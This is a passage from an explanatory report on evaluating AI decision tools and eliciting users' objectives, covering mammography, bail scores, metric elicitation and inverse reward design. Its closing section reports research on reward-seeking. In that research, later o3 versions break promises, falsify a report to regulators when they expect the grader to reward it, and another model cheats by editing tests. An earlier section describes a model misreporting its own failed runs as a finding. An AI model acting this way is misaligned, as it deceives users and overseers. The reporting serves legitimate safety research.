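| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and, according to an earlier analysis, had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Ecancer nonetheless presents the result as a finding that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was "non-inferior", which here meant ruling out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and AI narrowly met that standard. At these rates, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%.

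The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report this comparison only descriptively, and a difference of this size could be due to chance.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. If all 76 would soon have caused symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the other 65 may reflect a chance difference between the groups. Others may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them earlier could make treatment easier. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have made the woman ill.

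Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the radiologists with AI had missed 93 cancers, as the others did, but found 65 additional harmless ones, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, although no woman would have been better off.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a more optimistic interpretation. It takes the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection should find such cancers, but they can include some that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because if AI finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain to be found next time in the group screened with AI.

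The choice of endpoint also affects whether an upgrade looks worthwhile. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the AI version used in the trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. A developer who counted only screen-detected cancers would see clear progress, even though the newer version was no better at picking out the cancers that radiologists had missed.

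The trial already provides good evidence for using the system in a screening service that is short of radiologists, because the system greatly reduced the amount of reading and is unlikely to have raised interval cancers by a fifth. The evidence that it improves women's health is promising but weaker.

### Little effect in schools and courts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department sent schools a score predicting the dropout risk of every student in grades 6 to 9. The system used more than 40 facts about each student. Perdomo and colleagues found that the predictions were accurate but had little detectable effect.

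Part of the explanation may be how schools used the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no guidelines for acting on them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without such records, it's hard to know whether schools ignored the scores, gave students help that didn't work, or were already helping the same students. Teachers may already worry about a student who is failing and often absent, even without a model. Individual scores also add little if dropping out is concentrated in certain schools, because the state could then send help to those schools without ranking their students.

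*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Those outcomes are easier to change and quicker to measure than graduation, so this evidence doesn't necessarily conflict with a finding of no effect on graduation.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that American judges see when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It grades the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime on six levels, and adds a yes-or-no warning for violent crime (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Wisconsin that compared a judge's decisions with and without the PSA. Their analysis of the preliminary data found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions (*Experimental Evaluation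 of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

Changes in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The score appeared to widen an existing difference between the sexes but had no substantial effect on racial differences.

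They also asked whether the judge should have followed the score more closely. Their answer depends on how serious a community considers each of the two possible errors, as with the biopsy thresholds discussed earlier. If it does not consider missed court dates and new crimes serious enough, the PSA's recommendations may be unnecessarily harsh, and a judge who largely ignored them may have benefited defendants. Low compliance alone is therefore not evidence that people are using a tool badly.

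The result seems fairly typical. Dyevre's (2026) review of research on AI in judicial decisions, in *Man and Machine*, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This qualifies the New York bail simulation described earlier, which measured what a court could gain by following a model, because judges who receive a score may not follow it.

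Even a large effect on judges' decisions might not change whether defendants go free. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, explains that "release" there refers to the judge's decision. A defendant whom the judge releases counts as released in the trial, but may stay in jail because the arrest broke the terms of release on other charges.

### Grading a general AI model's work

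A general AI model can draft reports, write code and draw charts, so it doesn't support a single decision whose consequences a trial could measure. Developers and buyers compare such models mainly by benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many of these scores. It has also tested models on work that its own staff do, grading the results as it would an employee's.

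The two methods gave different results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's working standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly tied on the index. None of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the same average of 65% for both previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index at the time (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

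The percentages are also a proxy, since they measure the share of items satisfied on a marking scheme. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back every October output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who trusted that report would have been misled, no matter how many other items on the scheme it satisfied.

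Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so another employer might rank the models differently. The test also didn't measure how much staff achieve with a model's help, which could be a lot even if they have to correct its work. But its standard is close to the one users apply, which is whether they could use the result. Epoch dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

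### Choosing the endpoint

A trial can establish whether a tool changes an outcome, but someone must first decide which outcome should count. In the mammography trial, a woman who wants the best chance of finding any cancer early might choose AI because it found 76 additional cancers. Another, who fears surgery for something harmless, might want to wait for the next round of results. They could agree on the trial's findings and still prefer different screening. A larger trial would tell both women more about their options, but it wouldn't resolve this difference.

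Long-term effects are harder to include because tools change so quickly. The Swedish researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and published the main result in January 2026, when a newer version of the AI system already existed. All the radiologists in the trial were moderately or highly experienced. If AI takes over much of the routine reading, the next generation may have less practice, and a trial with today's experts can't show how well those future radiologists would catch the system's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise caution that their averages don't cover learning or skill retention.

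The effects of a tool can also depend on how many people use it, as with the monsoon forecasts. A sepsis alert might help each patient it flags in a trial, but if the whole hospital used it, staff might send more patients to intensive care than there are beds.

A trial of a decision-support tool used in court could estimate how many additional nights in jail prevent one crime. But a defendant who wants to go home and a possible victim who wants to be safe would still disagree about whether that tradeoff was fair.

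## Methods for finding out and writing down users' objectives

Someone has to say how bad each outcome is before a court can weigh nights in jail against crimes prevented, or a company can train a model on the consequences of its decisions. The people who know often can't express it as a number. Researchers have several methods for estimating it, which differ mainly in what information people have to provide.

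| Method | What people provide | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Metric elicitation | Choices between pairs of classifiers | How much worse one kind of error is than the other |
| Inferring loss from forecasts | A record of past forecasts | Whether the forecaster minds errors in one direction more |
| Participatory design | Models of their own priorities | A joint ranking of the options |
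| Inverse reward design | A written objective, and the situations they had in mind | Which other objectives they might have meant |

### Narrowing down a trade-off with comparisons

A doctor who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer may still know which of two sets of results is better. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, use such choices to find the metric by which the doctor judges a classifier. In the simplest version, the metric is

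a × (share of patients who are healthy and not flagged) + (1 − a) × (share who are ill and flagged)

The classifier that scores best on this metric flags every patient whose risk is at least a. The weight a is therefore the doctor's decision threshold, and researchers can find it by looking for the threshold whose results the doctor likes best.

Suppose a model gives the results below for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The doctor sees only the misses and false alarms. The last column gives the harm, counting a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio reflects how the doctor feels, but the doctor couldn't have stated it.

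| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 12.5% | 16 | 86 | 166 |
| 25% | 26 | 46 | 176 |
| 37.5% | 35 | 25 | 200 |
| 50% | 44 | 14 | 234 |
| 75% | 64 | 4 | 324 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 500 |

In the first round, the doctor compares the results at thresholds of 0% and 25%, then 25% and 50%, 50% and 75%, and 75% and 100%. The doctor prefers 25% to both of its neighbours. As the threshold rises, harm falls to a single low point and then rises, so the best threshold lies between 0 and 50%. The second round divides that range into quarters. The doctor prefers 12.5% to both 0% and 25%, so the best threshold lies below 25%. After these eight comparisons, the researchers know that this doctor considers a miss more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Each further round of four comparisons halves the range again.

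Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights of simulated users almost exactly, but simulated users always have well-defined preferences. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the method on ten people, using data on breast cancer. They stopped once the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 5 percentage points, which takes five rounds. For six people, a miss came out six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. For two it was about twice as bad, and for the other two it was 31 times as bad. The figure of 31 is imprecise because the final range of thresholds is compatible with anything from 20 to 63.

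Everyone in the study knew which error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. This is the best argument for asking people to compare results rather than estimate how much worse one error is.

Each person then made 15 more comparisons, and the inferred weights correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for these figures. They picked the pairs at random, and some random pairs have an obvious loser, such as a classifier that misses most cancers, so a standard set of weights might have predicted the choices nearly as well. Only two of the ten participants reported any knowledge of healthcare. The study shows that people can answer such questions, but not that their answers lead to better care.

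### Inferring a forecaster's costs from past errors

Professional forecasters leave a record of their errors, so researchers can try to infer their costs without asking them anything. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that a forecaster tries to minimise an adjustable version of squared error:

- α × error² if the outcome is higher than the forecast
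- (1 − α) × error² if the outcome is lower than the forecast

At the best forecast, a small change in either direction brings no gain. Over many forecasts, this means that

α × (total of underpredictions) = (1 − α) × (total of overpredictions)

so α is the total of overpredictions divided by the total of all errors. If a forecaster's underpredictions add up to 6 percentage points and the overpredictions to 4, α is 0.4. An overprediction then counts 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as an underprediction of the same size.

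Elliott and colleagues applied this to 108 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts of American economic growth. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average, a bias that economists had often interpreted as irrational. When the test for bias assumed that forecasters mind overpredicting and underpredicting equally, 29 of the 108 failed it, compared with about 5 expected by chance. When each forecaster was allowed a separate α, the number of failures fell to roughly the level expected by chance in most versions of the test. Most values of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest dislike of overpredicting would explain the bias.

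But some value of α fits any forecaster who errs in both directions, so a fitted α can't distinguish someone who underpredicts growth by mistake from someone who has good reason to be cautious. Elliott and colleagues therefore checked whether one α could explain a forecaster's errors in different circumstances, such as after large and small previous errors. A forecaster who ignored useful information would seem to have a different α in each. Elliott and colleagues concede that this check is weak with so few forecasts per person.

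The method also reveals the forecaster's losses from errors, which may differ from the client's. In a second survey, the values for six academics were closer to 0.5 than those for 27 forecasters in industry and banking. That would make sense if academics lose less by overpredicting, but the sample is tiny. Forecasters may also shade their forecasts to impress clients, in which case a client who adopted the inferred loss would be using one that reflects the forecaster's wish to impress.

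### Combining people's priorities by voting

Some decisions affect several groups. At 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food, someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but another may need the food more. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing an algorithm for this choice with the nonprofit's donors, volunteers, recipients and staff.

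Each participant built a model of their priorities, for example by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient one point for every other one ranked below it.

Suppose three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. B receives the donation, although a majority vote would have chosen A. So even if every model represents its owner perfectly, the voting rule can determine who gets the donation.

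Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the resulting algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers had been making decisions. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. This is promising, but a test on past donations can't show whether volunteers would accept the algorithm's choices or whether fewer people would go hungry. Lee and colleagues also caution that the way participants built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

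### Treating a written objective as evidence

People who write an objective usually have only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. The objective includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight in.

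In inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the written objective as evidence of what the engineer wanted. The method assumes that people tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

probability of writing an objective, given the true goal ∝ exp(β × how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in those situations)

The number β represents how good the engineer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the objective the engineer wrote.

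Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, and the true value of crossing a square of lava could be −10, 0 or +10 points. The engineer tested the robot only on maps without lava, where all three values lead to the same behaviour. The written objective therefore provides no evidence about which value is right, and the robot assigns them equal probability. On a new map, the robot can take 5 steps through one square of lava or 9 steps around it.

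| True value of lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |

Crossing the lava scores −5 on average, so a robot that maximised its expected score would still cross it. Uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, which is −15 for crossing the lava and −9 for going around it. A navigation app that developers had tested only in good weather could use the same reasoning to avoid a flooded road.

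On simulated maps where 5% of squares were lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the objective literally, even when they could not recognise lava as a separate type of terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the familiar types. The literal robots sometimes mistook lava for the target, while the labels made it harder for the others to infer which objectives the engineer might have meant.

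The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold that the engineer hadn't mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the method will be better used to identify questions for the designer. They didn't test it on objectives written by real designers, who may make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't account for. The robot also needs a record of which situations the designer considered. Such records may be scarce, since teams like the Brazilian one described earlier leave many requirements unwritten.

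### Unstable answers, disagreement and change

These methods work best if people have fairly stable priorities. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested whether they do by asking people in several sessions which of two patients should get a kidney. Models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may have changed how they decided.

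The questions can also influence the answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) cites research in which people considered a patient's criminal record and number of dependants morally relevant to who gets a kidney. A survey can't detect whether these facts matter to people if it omits them, but including them may prompt people to use them. Some of Ali and colleagues' participants wanted a description of what each error would mean for patients, and a vivid description of chemotherapy might well have produced different weights from one of a late diagnosis.

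One remedy is to ask the question again in different words and keep the whole range of answers. A range is often enough, as it was for the airport traveller. If one model is better than another across the whole range, the variation in answers doesn't affect the choice between them.

Disagreement between people is a different problem, because asking more careful questions won't remove it. Two of Ali and colleagues' participants may sincerely believe that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and two others that it is 31 times as bad. A figure in between would suit none of them. If each person faces a separate decision, a system can give them all the same probability and let them set their own thresholds. But a food donation can go to only one place, so someone has to combine people's priorities, by voting or another method.

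Goals can also change. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied Elliott and colleagues' approach to a moving window of forecasts, including those by the staff of the US Federal Reserve. Both the size and the direction of the inferred asymmetry changed over time. Developers can repeat the estimate regularly, but a short window contains few forecasts, which makes it harder to distinguish a real change from chance.

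Finally, the users may not be the people who bear the consequences. Even if researchers perfectly elicited the trade-off of a judge who uses a bail score, they would still lack the view of the defendant, who may be jailed. The food project addressed this by including recipients and volunteers as well as staff. Lee and colleagues contrast it with software for scheduling school start times in Boston, whose designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to families. The community objected, and the city didn't adopt the software. Participation makes such oversights less likely, but someone still has to decide whom to invite and how much each group's vote should count.

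### Stating objectives in ordinary language

People can describe their goals in their own words, as users of image generators do when they type a prompt. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) reviews how developers turn such requests into something a computer can optimise, such as scores for beauty and for how well the image matches the prompt.

Existing systems usually combine these scores with fixed weights. But someone planning a new kitchen may care mostly that the window is in the right place, while someone making a birthday card may care mostly about beauty. Users often discover what they want by looking at results and revising the prompt, so the first prompt is an incomplete statement of the goal. Yan and Cheng add that researchers often evaluate images with automated scores that share assumptions with the training objective. The scores and the objective can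 both improve without users liking the images any better.

Ellis and Huang's 2026 lottery experiment, described at the beginning, tested ordinary language more directly. Written instructions predicted people's later choices nearly as well as their earlier choices did, so plain language can convey a good deal about what someone wants. But the experiment covered only choices between lotteries, and the agent followed the instructions without being trained on them. Training a system on an instruction such as "get me there on time without making me rush" raises a further problem, because training rewards whatever satisfies the software's interpretation of those words, even if the user meant something else.

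### Why a carefully written objective remains a proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so a system has to optimise an approximation. All the methods described above use such approximations. For example, metric elicitation gives every missed cancer the same weight, although missing a fast-growing cancer is worse than missing a slow-growing one. Training a model with that weight does not teach it to prioritise finding fast-growing cancers.

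General AI models raise a further problem that would remain even if the written objective were perfect. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what users want.

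Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, also published the work on OpenAI's alignment blog in July 2026 as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

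gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader rewards it) − (how often it does so when users prefer it)

A positive gap means that the model's output favors the grader's wishes over the other party's. The documents had to make these wishes conflict, because in early experiments models treated different parties as wanting the same thing.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, although a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

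They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Preferences between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

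In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using the tool. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
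|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing only the first condition would have suggested that training had made the model more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

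The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it doesn't show how a model behaves after safety training. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Bias in the documents could make a model favour the grader, but it is less likely to explain the growing gap, because the researchers used the same documents for every version. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open-weight model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

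A model that predicts driving times has no beliefs about its loss function, so this problem doesn't arise for it. For models that can form such beliefs, adding more examples of what users want may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those too. Even after carefully eliciting users' priorities and building them into a grader, developers still need to test what the model does when it predicts that the grader will reward something else.
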